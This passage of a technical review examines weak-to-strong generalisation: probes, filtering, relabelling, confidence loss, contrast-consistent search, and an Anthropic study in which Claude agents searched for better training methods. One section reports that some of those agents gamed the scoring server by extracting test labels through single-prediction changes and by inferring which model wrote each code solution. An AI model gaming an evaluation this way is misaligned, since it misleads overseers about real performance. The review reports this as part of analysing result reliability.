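In 2024 EleutherAI tested all three uses of a probe on open models. The weak supervisor was Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the strong model was Llama 3 8B, which has sixteen times as many parameters. Predicting with a probe, filtering with it and relabelling with it all did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning, apart from occasional wins on individual datasets.

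### Datasets, students and probes

EleutherAI used the 22 language datasets of Burns and colleagues, included SciQ twice (with and without a supporting passage) and added two other datasets, for a total of 25. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored almost perfectly on four of these (OpenBookQA and three collections of moral judgements), so there was no gap to recover. The near-perfect score of such a small supervisor on OpenBookQA's science questions is surprising, and converting them to a yes-or-no task may have left a cue that gives the answer away. The fine-tuned student outperformed its supervisor on each of the other 21 datasets.

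The team trained all the models for three passes through the data with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns small corrections to them. They stopped each student early, based on its AUC on held-out weak labels. By default, the students also trained with the confidence loss described below, which mixes each weak label with the student's own current prediction. The baseline for the probes therefore already relied partly on the strong model's predictions.

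The probes learned from the activations of the pretrained Llama model at layer 16 of 32, with $k = 50$ for kNN and an L2 penalty of 0.01 for logistic regression. To see what this penalty does, suppose it enters the loss as $\alpha\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, as in the earlier formula. When a logistic probe's predictions are near 0.5, its loss is close to a squared error, and a direction with variance $s^2$ keeps roughly the fraction

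$$
\frac{s^2}{s^2+8\alpha}
$$

of its unregularised contribution. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 93%, one with variance 0.08 keeps half, and one with variance 0.001 keeps about 1%.

### Direct prediction

In the first experiment, the team scored the probes' own predictions on the test set. The probes did poorly on many datasets, and some PGRs were extremely low, presumably far below zero. On a few datasets, a probe beat the fine-tuned student.

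Those few wins are weak evidence for probes. The three experiments include seven variants (two probes for prediction, three methods for filtering and two probes for relabelling), which makes 147 comparisons with fine-tuning across the 21 datasets. Some variants would beat fine-tuning on some datasets through run-to-run variation alone. A developer would also need to know in advance which datasets favour a probe, and the results offer no way to predict this.

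The very low PGRs are more informative. A probe that copied every one of the supervisor's errors would have a PGR of 0, so a probe with a PGR well below 0 has lost some of the information in its training labels.

### Filtering

In the second experiment, the team dropped the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label, then fine-tuned the student on the rest. Filtering also did worse than training on all the weak labels.

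Dropping a fixed 10% of examples suits some datasets better than others. If 300 of 10,000 weak labels are wrong, at least 700 of the 1,000 examples the filter drops have correct labels. If thousands are wrong, as in the earlier example, even a perfect filter leaves many of them in the data.

Because the weak labels are probabilities, the filter may also tend to remove the supervisor's most confident judgements where the probe contradicts them. Suppose the filter measures disagreement as the difference between the probe's probability and the supervisor's, and the probe gives two examples a probability of 0.2. A weak label of 0.95 differs from this by 0.75, and one of 0.6 by 0.4, so the filter drops the 0.95 label first. But if the supervisor is reasonably well calibrated, that label is much less likely to be wrong than the other.

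The supervisor is sometimes right when the strong model is wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this happens, using EleutherAI's code with 12 pairs of newer models and 15 datasets. On average, the supervisor was right on 79.2% of test examples, a strong model fine-tuned on trusted labels was right on 86.3%, and at least one of them was right on 89.2%. The two therefore disagreed on 12.9% of examples, and the supervisor was right in 22% of those disagreements. Even a filter based on a strong model fine-tuned on trusted labels would discard some correct labels, and one based on a probe fitted to weak labels would probably discard more.

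The third filtering method was TopoFilter, which first drops every example outside the largest connected group for its label. EleutherAI again set $k$ to 50 and adjusted the second step so that the method removed 10% of the data in total. This was impossible on seven datasets because the first step alone removed more than 10%.

That is a lot for a first step with 50 neighbours, because if an example's neighbours were a random mix of two equally common labels, about 25 would share its label and it would almost certainly stay connected. One possible explanation is that the activations form many separate clusters unrelated to the labels. Some of these datasets, such as the reading tests MultiRC and QuAIL, ask several questions about the same passage, and inputs that share a long passage probably lie close together whether or not the proposed answers are correct. The largest group would then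 be a set of inputs with similar passages, and TopoFilter would discard good examples about everything else. The same clustering would hurt a kNN probe, because an input's neighbours would share its subject but not necessarily its true label.

### Relabelling

In the third experiment, the team fine-tuned the student on the probe's predictions. This also did worse than fine-tuning on the original weak labels.

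The probe relabelled the examples it had been fitted on, so the labels it was supposed to correct were also its training labels. This hardly matters for a kNN probe, since an example's own label is at most one of 50 votes. A logistic probe with thousands of weights can fit some wrong labels individually and then reproduce them.

Goel and colleagues measured this effect in fine-tuned students. They took examples that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model fine-tuned on trusted labels got right. The weak-to-strong student was right on 72% of these examples in the test set, but only 56% in its own training set. A developer could avoid the problem by splitting the data into ten parts and labelling each part with a probe fitted to the other nine. EleutherAI's post does not mention testing this.

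Relabelling may also make the remaining errors easier to learn. A linear probe's prediction is a simple function of the student's activations, so the student can reproduce it with only small changes to its weights. A small model's errors may be harder to learn because they can depend on quirks that the student barely represents. When Burns and colleagues built supervisors from part of a student's activations on SciQ, the student copied most of the supervisors' errors. Probe labels could therefore be more accurate than weak labels and still produce a worse student.

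### The sweeps over k, penalty and layer

EleutherAI varied the settings to see whether the results would improve, and plotted each probe's AUC minus that of the weak labels. No combination of settings was clearly better than the original. On some datasets the kNN probe gradually improved as $k$ rose above 50, but on most it steadily got worse. Logistic regression did best with a penalty of about 0.01, "when it works at all". Activations from the middle layers were slightly better than those from the early or late layers.

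These results are evidence against the idea that heavier regularisation will recover the truth. In the earlier example with salient truth, every increase in the penalty raised accuracy, and a larger neighbourhood averaged out the heuristic's effect. Here accuracy stopped improving at a moderate penalty, and for kNN it had usually stopped improving by $k = 50$. The penalty of 0.01 probably helps by removing low-variance directions that a probe would otherwise use to fit individual labels. A larger penalty seems to remove more of the truth than of the error.

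A logistic probe should peak at a moderate penalty if truth lies along directions of middling variance, with salient but irrelevant features having more variance and noise having less. The logistic result therefore does not mean that truth has low variance. As the penalty grows, the probe approaches the difference between the two class means, which gives full weight to any salient feature on which the classes happen to differ. For example, if weakly labelled positives are slightly longer than negatives and length is very salient, length can dominate the probe even though truth is also fairly salient.

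The decline of kNN probes has a similar explanation. A wider neighbourhood helps only if the new neighbours usually share the input's true class. This can remain true for hundreds of neighbours when a property divides the whole dataset into two broad regions, as the sentiment of a review might. The correctness of a proposed answer is less likely to divide a dataset this way, because the fiftieth nearest question may be about the same subject but the five-hundredth is probably about something else.

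The team compared settings using trusted test labels, which a developer would lack, but tried only two standard probes with a few adjustable settings. A different way of summarising the activations might have done better. EleutherAI's post does not specify which token's activations the probes used. This may matter, because EleutherAI's later post on attention probes cites a study in which last-token probes did worse than every method that combines several tokens.

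### Training the strong model on its own predictions

Probes are one way to rely more on the strong model's prior. EleutherAI also tried strong-to-strong training, in which the fine-tuned student supplies the labels instead of a probe. After ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning, the student relabels its own training set, and a fresh copy of the pretrained strong model trains on the new labels. The team did this twice in a row.

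This method did not consistently improve performance. The argument for it is that the first copy is usually more accurate than its supervisor, so its labels should be better than the supervisor's. A second copy that imitates those labels perfectly should do no worse than the first, and it should do better if it corrects some of the first copy's errors, as the first copy corrected some of the supervisor's.

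One reason may be that the student's labels are less accurate on its training set than its test score suggests, as in Goel and colleagues' figures of 56% and 72%. Another possible reason is that the two copies start from the same weights. The first copy corrects the supervisor's errors that don't fit the strong model's representation well. The remaining errors fit it better, so a second copy is unlikely to correct them.

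If a fine-tuned student's more accurate labels don't produce a better student, there is little reason to expect a probe's less accurate labels to do so. To help, a probe would need to make errors that the student can correct, but its errors come from the strong model's own activations. EleutherAI also points out that after many rounds, the student might converge to whatever function is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task. A probe with a very strong penalty carries the same risk.

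### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues introduced another way to give the student's own judgement more weight. Their confidence loss trains the student towards the target

$$
(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)
$$

where $f_w(x)$ is the weak label and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded up to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and down to 0 otherwise. (Here $\alpha$ is a mixing weight, not a penalty.) EleutherAI used $\alpha = 0.5$ and set $t$ to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half of them round up.

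Suppose the threshold is 0.45 and the student gives an input a probability of 0.3, which rounds to 0. If the weak label is 0.6, the target is 0.3, which equals the student's prediction, so training doesn't push it either way. If the weak label is 0.95, the target is 0.475. Training then raises the student's prediction, and if it passes 0.45, it rounds to 1 and the target jumps to 0.975. Confident weak labels are therefore more likely than uncertain ones to reverse the student's prediction, which is almost the opposite of what happens with a filter that removes confident labels first.

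The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. EleutherAI still called the evidence weak, because a one-sided paired t-test on the average difference gave $p = 0.135$, and a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave $p = 0.079$.

A sign test, which only counts wins, gives a different impression. If each loss were equally likely to win on any dataset, 16 or more wins out of 21 would have a probability of

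$$
\frac{1}{2^{21}}\sum_{j=16}^{21}\binom{21}{j}\approx 0.013
$$

The tests differ because the margins were large on the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse. For the Wilcoxon test to give 0.079, those five must have an average rank of about 15 when all 21 differences are ordered from smallest to largest, compared with an overall average of 11. So the confidence loss seems to help slightly on most datasets and hurt more on a few. The sign test also treats the datasets as independent, although two of them are versions of SciQ.

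Two members of the EleutherAI team did not find even this small benefit in a follow-up with the same two models, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024). They compared several ways of training Llama 3 8B on a limited labelling budget. When weak labels cost a tenth as much as trusted ones, training with the confidence loss was never more accurate than ordinary training, averaged over three datasets. It was equally accurate at one budget and one percentage point less accurate at four others, which is within the variation between runs.

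Model size may explain this. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI report that the confidence loss brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks when its supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2. EleutherAI estimated where its own models would fall in OpenAI's experiments by assuming that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. On these assumptions, Llama 3 8B used about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and the confidence loss also had little effect in that range in OpenAI's experiments. The estimate is rough because Meta trained Llama 3 on far more text than is usual for a model of its size.

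Two other losses also failed to beat cross-entropy convincingly. One replaced the student's rounded prediction with its actual probability, which in effect penalises uncertain answers. The other trained the student only on examples it was still unsure about.

### Had fine-tuning already found everything?

Several results count against EleutherAI's suggestion, made after many failed attempts, that ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning "may already be close to eliciting everything" the strong model knows about these tasks. If the suggestion were right, probes would have failed because there was little left to recover.

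EleutherAI reports that in many cases the student did worse than the strong ceiling, so fine-tuning on weak labels did not always elicit everything the strong model could do. Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong students averaged 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for their supervisors and 86.3% for the ceiling, so they recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and ceiling averages. Burns and colleagues likewise concluded that plain fine-tuning on weak labels fell far short of recovering their strong models' full capabilities.

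Trusted labels may also teach the strong model new things, which would put the ceiling above what the model already knew. Mallen and Belrose argue that this is a small part of the effect. In their experiments, a few dozen or a few hundred examples were often enough for a model to answer unrelated questions with some accuracy. Those examples could not have taught it the answers, so it must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. This is convincing for the first few hundred labels, but the model could still learn something new from several thousand.

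They also found that fine-tuning on weak labels worked better when they put two weakly labelled examples in front of every input. With up to 650 weak labels and no trusted ones, this raised accuracy on their three datasets from 70% to 75%. With trusted labels and a much larger budget, the model reached 87%.

Part of the improvement may only mean that the prompted student needs fewer labels, since a student with the confidence loss also reached 75% with ten times as many weak labels. Mallen and Belrose think the prompt works by making the task more salient in the model's activations. If that is right, the prompt might help a probe even more than it helps fine-tuning, because training a probe doesn't change the model's weights and so can't make a property more salient, but they did not test this.

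Theory also gives a reason for doubt. *A Statistical Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, 2024) treats the problem as transferring a hidden concept from the weak model to the strong one, and proves a version of the earlier claim that naive fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits. It also proves that a refinement-based method can overcome these limits under the paper's assumptions, but this does not show that any better method would have worked on these datasets.

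EleutherAI's failed attempts are weak evidence about how much knowledge remains, because they all combine the same weak labels with the same strong model's judgement and add no new information. Their failure suggests that this combination is hard to improve, at least for models of this size.

### Why the probes might have failed

If fine-tuning had not drawn out all of the strong model's knowledge, something else must have limited the probes. The main candidates are that a linear probe may read only part of that knowledge from the activations, and that the weak labels may contain systematic errors. Fitting a probe to trusted labels at the same layer would largely distinguish between these explanations, but the post reports no such probe. Its strong ceiling comes from a fine-tuned model, so it measures what Llama can learn rather than what a probe can read.

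Suppose that on some dataset the weak labels have an AUC of 0.75, the ceiling is 0.90 and the probe trained on weak labels reaches 0.72. If a probe trained on trusted labels reached only 0.75, label errors would explain very little of the shortfall, and handling the weak labels better could not make the probe useful. If it reached 0.88, the property would be readable from the activations and label errors would explain most of the shortfall. A second control, a probe trained on trusted labels flipped at random, as in Burns and colleagues' work, would help to identify the kind of error. The table shows the results expected from each cause.

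| Main cause of failure | Probe on trusted labels | Probe on randomly flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Property is not linearly readable | Poor | Poor |
| Weak labels have systematic errors | Good | Good |
| Probe overfits individual wrong labels | Good | Poor |

Without these controls, the best evidence for why the probes failed is how badly they did. Copying systematic errors can lower the PGR to 0 but not below it. A strong penalty can push it below 0 by making the probe follow a salient heuristic, as in the earlier example, but a weaker penalty would then have raised it again. EleutherAI tried other penalties and found none clearly better. Limited readability, perhaps combined with too few examples for the number of weights, therefore seems the more likely explanation on the datasets where logistic regression hardly worked. On datasets where a probe only matched its supervisor, systematic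 errors could fully explain the result.

OpenAI's results also point to readability, since probes trained on trusted labels averaged 72%, against 82% for fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues tested newer open models. They measured each strong model's initial accuracy by training only a new classification layer on it, which is in effect a probe on its final activations. These probes averaged 75.1%, about four percentage points less than the weak supervisor. The paper does not specify whether they were trained on trusted or weak labels, but neither possibility favours relabelling. Either probes were less accurate than the weak labels even when trained on trusted ones, or they again did worse than the labels they learned from.

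Goel and colleagues found separate evidence that the overlap in errors matters. They measured how similar the supervisor's and the strong model's predictions were before training, beyond the similarity expected by chance given their accuracies. The more similar the predictions were, the less the strong model gained from training on weak labels, with a correlation of −0.85. After adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which was still statistically significant. This fits the idea that a strong model mainly corrects errors it wouldn't have made itself. It might also explain why EleutherAI's results varied so much between datasets, although nobody has tested this for probes.

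The instability of PGR probably exaggerates the failures rather than causing them. Logistic regression also failed on some datasets in the sweeps, which used plain differences in AUC and so avoided this instability.

A more serious limitation is that EleutherAI tested only one pair of models. Goel and colleagues dropped three of the smallest supervisors from their analysis, including the half-billion-parameter model from a newer Qwen generation, because on some tasks these supervisors were less accurate than the untrained student with its new classification layer. Training on their labels then made the student worse. EleutherAI's supervisor was the same size and from an older generation, so the probes might have done better with a more accurate supervisor. EleutherAI also warns that its negative results may not hold for larger models. A larger strong model might represent the same properties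 more linearly.

The team concludes that developers need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision, because a method that usually generalises well can still fail on a particular task. For probes, this set could be fairly small. For example, if a probe and a fine-tuned student disagree on 15% of inputs and one is four percentage points more accurate overall, about 370 trusted labels would put the expected difference two standard errors from zero, which is usually enough to identify the better one.

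## Selecting weak labels that fit the strong model's embeddings

EleutherAI's filters, which dropped a tenth of the weak labels, made the student worse. Three other studies also used the strong model's activations to choose or adjust weak labels, and they report gains, some very large. Each differs from EleutherAI's experiment in several ways, so it is hard to tell how much the activations contributed to the gains. In these studies, *embedding* usually means the vector that represents a whole input.

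### Examples with an easy and a hard pattern

A correct weak label may still teach the strong model nothing new. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, distinguish easy patterns, which both the weak and strong models can learn, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can learn. In film reviews, the word "terrible" might be an easy pattern and sarcasm a hard one. If a sarcastic review also contains "terrible", the weak model labels it correctly because of that word, and the strong model can use the label to learn how sarcasm works. The strong model can then classify sarcastic reviews without such words, on which the weak model would do no better than chance. The *overlap density* of a dataset is the share of its examples that contain both kinds of pattern.

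This works only if the student doesn't copy its supervisor exactly. Suppose a hard pattern $H$ is always 1 or −1 and matches the true label, while an easy pattern $E$ matches it on 90% of the overlap examples. The supervisor's label is simply $E$. A ridge probe trained on the overlap examples gives the hard pattern a weight of

$$
w_H=\frac{0.8\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-0.64}
$$

Without a penalty, the probe's weight on the hard pattern is zero, and the probe copies its supervisor. With any positive penalty, the weight is positive, so the probe is right on every example that has only the hard pattern. It still follows the easy pattern when the two conflict, so its accuracy on examples with both patterns stays at 90%. If half of the test examples have only the hard pattern and the other half have both, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the probe 95%. The main theorem of Shin and colleagues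 requires a comparable assumption, that the student usually gives similar inputs the same prediction.

In real data nobody knows which examples contain a hard pattern, so Shin and colleagues look for overlap examples in two steps:

1. They find an abrupt change in the supervisor's confidence across the examples. Those below the change count as hard-only, because a supervisor that can't use the hard pattern should be unsure about them.
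2. They take the inner product of each remaining embedding with every hard-only embedding and record the largest absolute value. Examples with high values count as overlap examples and the rest as easy-only.

A hypothetical embedding with separate easy and hard parts shows why the second step could work. The inner product of a hard-only example $(0,h')$ with an overlap example $(e,h)$ is $h\cdot h'$, while its inner product with an easy-only example $(e,0)$ is zero. With noise, the scores for the two kinds of example overlap, and the paper's guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,000 dimensions, the squared length of the hard pattern must be about 150 times the noise variance per dimension to lower the bound on the chance of misordering two examples to 37%.

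The experiments used EleutherAI's two models and 19 of its datasets, with linear probes as students. The median share of overlap examples this detection method found in a dataset was 46%, with a range from 13% in PAWS, which tests paraphrases, to 77% in Amazon reviews. Shin and colleagues then built training sets of a fixed size, varying the share of overlap examples from 0% to 100%. Students generally improved as this share rose. On some datasets they approached the strong ceiling, but on others they stayed near their supervisor's performance or fell below it.

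A higher share of overlap examples also means fewer hard-only ones, which have the least reliable labels, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner labels. Simulated data helped to separate the two effects. Adding easy-only examples, whose labels were mostly right, did not improve accuracy on hard-only test examples, while adding overlap examples did. Hard-only examples mistaken for overlap examples slowed learning considerably, whereas easy-only ones did little harm until they made up about 30% of the selection.

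Because these training sets had a fixed size, the experiment tests which examples are more useful but doesn't test whether discarding the others helps. On Amazon reviews, each controlled set had about 1,150 of the 5,000 available examples. The examples a filter keeps must be good enough to make up for the ones it drops. The method may be more useful for deciding which data to collect. When one source had 90% overlap examples and another had 10%, an algorithm that gradually favoured the better source outperformed random sampling on Amazon reviews and on DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. Shin and colleagues don't expect this to work where overlap examples are rare or hard to detect.

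### Keeping the best half

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study by Wen and colleagues in which nine AI agents running on its Claude Opus 4.6 model looked for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings and sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

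A method called Overlap Density reached 0.75. Despite its name, it doesn't try to separate easy patterns from hard ones. It gives every training example four scores:

- Probe agreement is the probability that a logistic probe gives to the weak label. The probe is *cross-fitted*, which means that it learns from other parts of the data and never sees the label it scores.
- Neighbour agreement is the share of the nearest embeddings that have the same weak label.
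- Density is higher when the nearest neighbours are closer.
- The entropy score is highest when the supervisor's probability is about 0.11 or 0.89, so it favours labels that are fairly confident but not extreme.

The method standardises each score to a common scale, written $z$, and adds them with adjustable weights:

$$
z(s_{\text{probe}})+w_2\,z(s_{\text{neighbour}})+w_3\,z(s_{\text{density}})+w_4\,z(s_{\text{entropy}})
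$$

The method keeps the half of the examples with the highest totals, balances the two classes, and fine-tunes the strong model on their original weak labels.

Cross-fitting stops the probe from giving a high score to a wrong label it has memorised, but systematic errors can still score highly, for example if the supervisor always prefers the longer reply. The entropy score offers some protection against these errors. The agents reasoned that an extremely confident label may come from a shortcut.

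Another of the agents' methods, the MDL Curriculum, reached 0.68 without using embeddings, which suggests that they account for only a small part of the 0.75. It trains the student on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then continues on all of it. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap of 0.07 does not measure the probe's contribution. The human researchers had also tried training on confident weak labels, but none of their methods exceeded 0.23. Most of the improvement over the human baseline was therefore possible without a probe or a neighbour vote.

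### Contrast-consistent search

The other method that uses activations starts from a probe that needs no labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into a *contrast pair*, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". A linear probe reads the model's activations for the two texts and gives each a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training minimises the average of

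$$
\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2
$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could reach zero loss by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 if both are 0.5.

A probe could also reach a loss near zero by checking only whether the text ends in "Yes". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for the "No" texts. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this step as removing the most salient difference within the pairs, and points out that the next most salient one may not be knowledge either.

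CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted so that "Yes" and "No" were equally common, averaged 67.2%, and logistic regression with trusted labels averaged 83.7%. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns, Ye and colleagues chose whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set, and a developer without trusted labels would need another way to decide.

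*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions, not only truth, can satisfy the loss perfectly. For example, if $h$ is 1 for questions about animals and 0 for all others, setting $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$ gives a loss of zero. Which property a real probe finds depends on the activations and on how training proceeds. The paper also cites a calculation by Emmons that taking the most salient direction in the differences between paired activations is about 97–98% as effective as CCS. The consistency loss therefore seems to add little, and CCS has much the same bias as a heavily regularised probe.

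### Reweighting with an unsupervised probe

The agents adapted CCS to pairs of chatbot replies by showing the strong model each pair in both orders. Swapping the replies should reverse the answer to "is the first reply better?" But it also reverses the answer to "is the first reply longer?", so a probe that tracks length satisfies this version of the loss as well as one that tracks quality.

The method, which reached a PGR of 0.93, fits a CCS probe at every layer and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It chooses the sign that agrees with most of the weak labels. Each training example then gets the weight

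$$
\begin{cases}\max(c_{\text{probe}},c_{\text{weak}}) & \text{if the probe and the weak label agree}\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,\min(c_{\text{probe}},c_{\text{weak}}) & \text{if they disagree}\end{cases}
$$

where $c$ is the confidence of each and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an example would get a weight of 0.9 for agreement and 0.08 for disagreement. The method draws a new training set according to these weights and fine-tunes the strong model on it for one pass, still using the weak labels.

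Training then continues without labels. An *evolution strategy* makes small random changes to the student's LoRA weights, tries each change and its opposite, and moves the weights in the direction that scores better. The score is higher when predictions are confident and reverse when the replies swap places, so it is close to the CCS loss applied to the student's own answers. The procedure runs with 16 random seeds, and the final prediction is the average of the 16 students' predictions, excluding the most extreme ones.

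The probe therefore affects only which examples the student sees in its one pass of ordinary training. The evolution strategy, swapping replies and averaging 16 students could all raise PGR without the probe. Wen and colleagues published no result for the same method without the CCS weights. If the strong ceiling comes from a single model, averaging 16 students also gives an advantage unrelated to label quality.

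### How much the agents' scores can be trusted

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set effectively served as a validation set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. This favours lucky runs. If a method's true PGR is 0.60 and its runs vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 runs would score about 0.73 on average. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation.

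Some agents also extracted test labels by changing the prediction for a single example and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. On the coding task, an agent grouped similar solutions to work out which language model had written each one, then used the fact that some groups contained more correct code. Selecting labels by their embedding neighbours could exploit a cue like that unintentionally. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

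Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.23 and 0.97. The team tested the agents' best method on maths and coding tasks that were not used to develop it, and it reached PGRs of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. Another method reached 0.75 on maths but did worse than the supervisor on coding. The team could adjust settings for the new tasks but could not change the methods. Neither method appears to be one of the two described above, so it is still unknown whether selection by embeddings transfers to new tasks.

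The study also tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78. It estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's own choice between the two replies. On production data, the model's choice was too uncertain to correct many labels. The method uses the model's answers and no probe, so this result is little evidence about probes, but it does show that a large gain on a pair of small models can disappear at production scale.

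### Smoothing weak labels over neighbours

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep all the examples and adjust the labels. They first train a classifier to estimate P(IK), the probability that the strong model knows the answer to a question. This requires trusted labels, which they take from ARC, a separate set of science questions. When P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on the strong model's own answer. For the other questions it trains on a smoothed weak label:

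$$
0.9\,\tilde y+0.1\sum_j a_j\,y_j
$$

Here $\tilde y$ is the weak label, and $y_j$ is the current label of another example in the graph, which is either a weak label or the strong model's answer. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for examples whose final-layer embeddings have a larger inner product with the question's embedding. This averaging changes labels only slightly, unlike a kNN vote. A weak label of 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.2 becomes 0.56, and only labels between about 0.44 and 0.56 can cross 0.5.

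The student was Qwen-14B and the supervisor Qwen-1.8B. The table gives the PGR for the full method and for versions with parts removed.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Smoothed weak labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) trained alongside, but not used to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| P(IK) used to choose labels, no smoothing | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
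| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Smoothing alone helped on two datasets and made no difference on the third, CosmosQA, which tests commonsense reading. Accuracy on SciQ rose by 1.8 percentage points, which is surprisingly large given how little the labels change, and some of the gain may be variation between runs. Adding smoothing to the rest of the method raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.7 points.

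Trusted labels from ARC account for a larger part of the improvement. Training on them at the same time, without using P(IK) to choose labels, raised PGR by 0.09 to 0.20. With GPT-2, a much weaker supervisor, the full method reached 0.65, 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.46, 0.04 and 0.21 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is moderate evidence that a strong model can help correct weak labels if a developer has trusted labels for a related task, but the evidence for smoothing itself is weaker.

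### Why one filter failed and another succeeded

EleutherAI's filters are most comparable to the agents' Overlap Density, because both methods fine-tune the strong model on a selected subset of the weak labels.

| | EleutherAI's filters | Overlap Density |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Qwen1.5 0.5B | Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat |
| Strong model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 4B Base |
| Task | 21 yes-or-no datasets | Preferences between chatbot replies |
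| Share of data dropped | 10% | 50% |
| Basis for selection | One probe, or connections between neighbours | Probe, neighbours, density and the supervisor's confidence |
| Comparison | Training on all weak labels | Best of four human-tuned methods |
| Result | Worse | PGR of 0.75 against 0.23 |

The share of data dropped could greatly change the error rate of the labels that remain. Suppose 30% of the weak labels are wrong. A perfect filter that drops 10% of the data leaves an error rate of 22%. A filter that drops half the data leaves 14%, even if it is only twice as likely to drop a wrong label as a correct one. However, dropping more data leaves fewer examples to train on. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag) describes this as a trade-off between the number of weak labels and their precision. It shows that using all the labels is not always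 best, and it selects subsets by how well labels agree with those of nearby examples in a pretrained model's embeddings. The trade-off favours a strict filter when the supervisor makes many mistakes and the strong model needs few examples.

The task may matter for a similar reason. Ordinary weak-to-strong fine-tuning recovers little of the gap on preference data, as OpenAI also found, so a better method has more room to improve. On many of EleutherAI's datasets, ordinary fine-tuning already worked well, and dropping examples could easily hurt more than it helped.

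The choice of models seems a less likely explanation. The two supervisors are nearly the same, and Shin and colleagues, using EleutherAI's own pair of models, found useful differences between examples. However, their students were probes, and a fine-tuned student may depend less on the selection. Qwen3 is also newer than Llama 3, and its embeddings may represent the relevant properties better.

The additional signals and the tuning are harder to rule out. The MDL Curriculum's result of 0.68 suggests that the supervisor's confidence provides much of the useful information, and a filter that ranks examples by their disagreement with a probe tends to drop confident labels first. The agents could also tune their methods using feedback from the test set, while EleutherAI used default settings for its filters. The most plausible explanation is therefore a combination of stricter selection, better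 use of the supervisor's confidence and much more tuning, with a small contribution from the embeddings.

A fairly small experiment could test this. For each pair of models, it would fine-tune students on all the weak labels and on subsets chosen in four ways: at random, by the supervisor's confidence, by cross-fitted probe and neighbour agreement, and by all the signals together. Each selection rule would be tried twice, dropping 10% of the data and then 50%. The experimenter would fix every setting on separate datasets and score each student once on an untouched test set. With five seeds, each pair needs 45 runs per dataset, and Wen and colleagues report that a fine-tuning run with their models takes less than two hours. The human preference data in EleutherAI's collection would be a good starting point because it resembles the agents' task.

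If the embeddings matter, subsets chosen by probe and neighbour agreement should produce better students than equally large subsets chosen by confidence. If the share of data kept is the main cause, the same rule should fail when it keeps 10% of the data and succeed when it keeps 50%. If no rule beats training on all the labels once the settings are fixed in advance, the agents' advantage probably came from tuning on the test set. For the 0.93 method, the equivalent test would replace the CCS weights with equal weights and keep the evolution strategy and the 16 seeds unchanged.

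## Tests in which truth competes with other salient features

The activations that help a probe correct weak labels also contain other salient features, which the probe may learn instead of truth. Researchers have tested which feature a probe learns by building models and datasets in which they know the competing feature. Most of these tests train the probe on correct labels for easier questions, or without labels, so they show what the activations contribute when no weak labels are involved.

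### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

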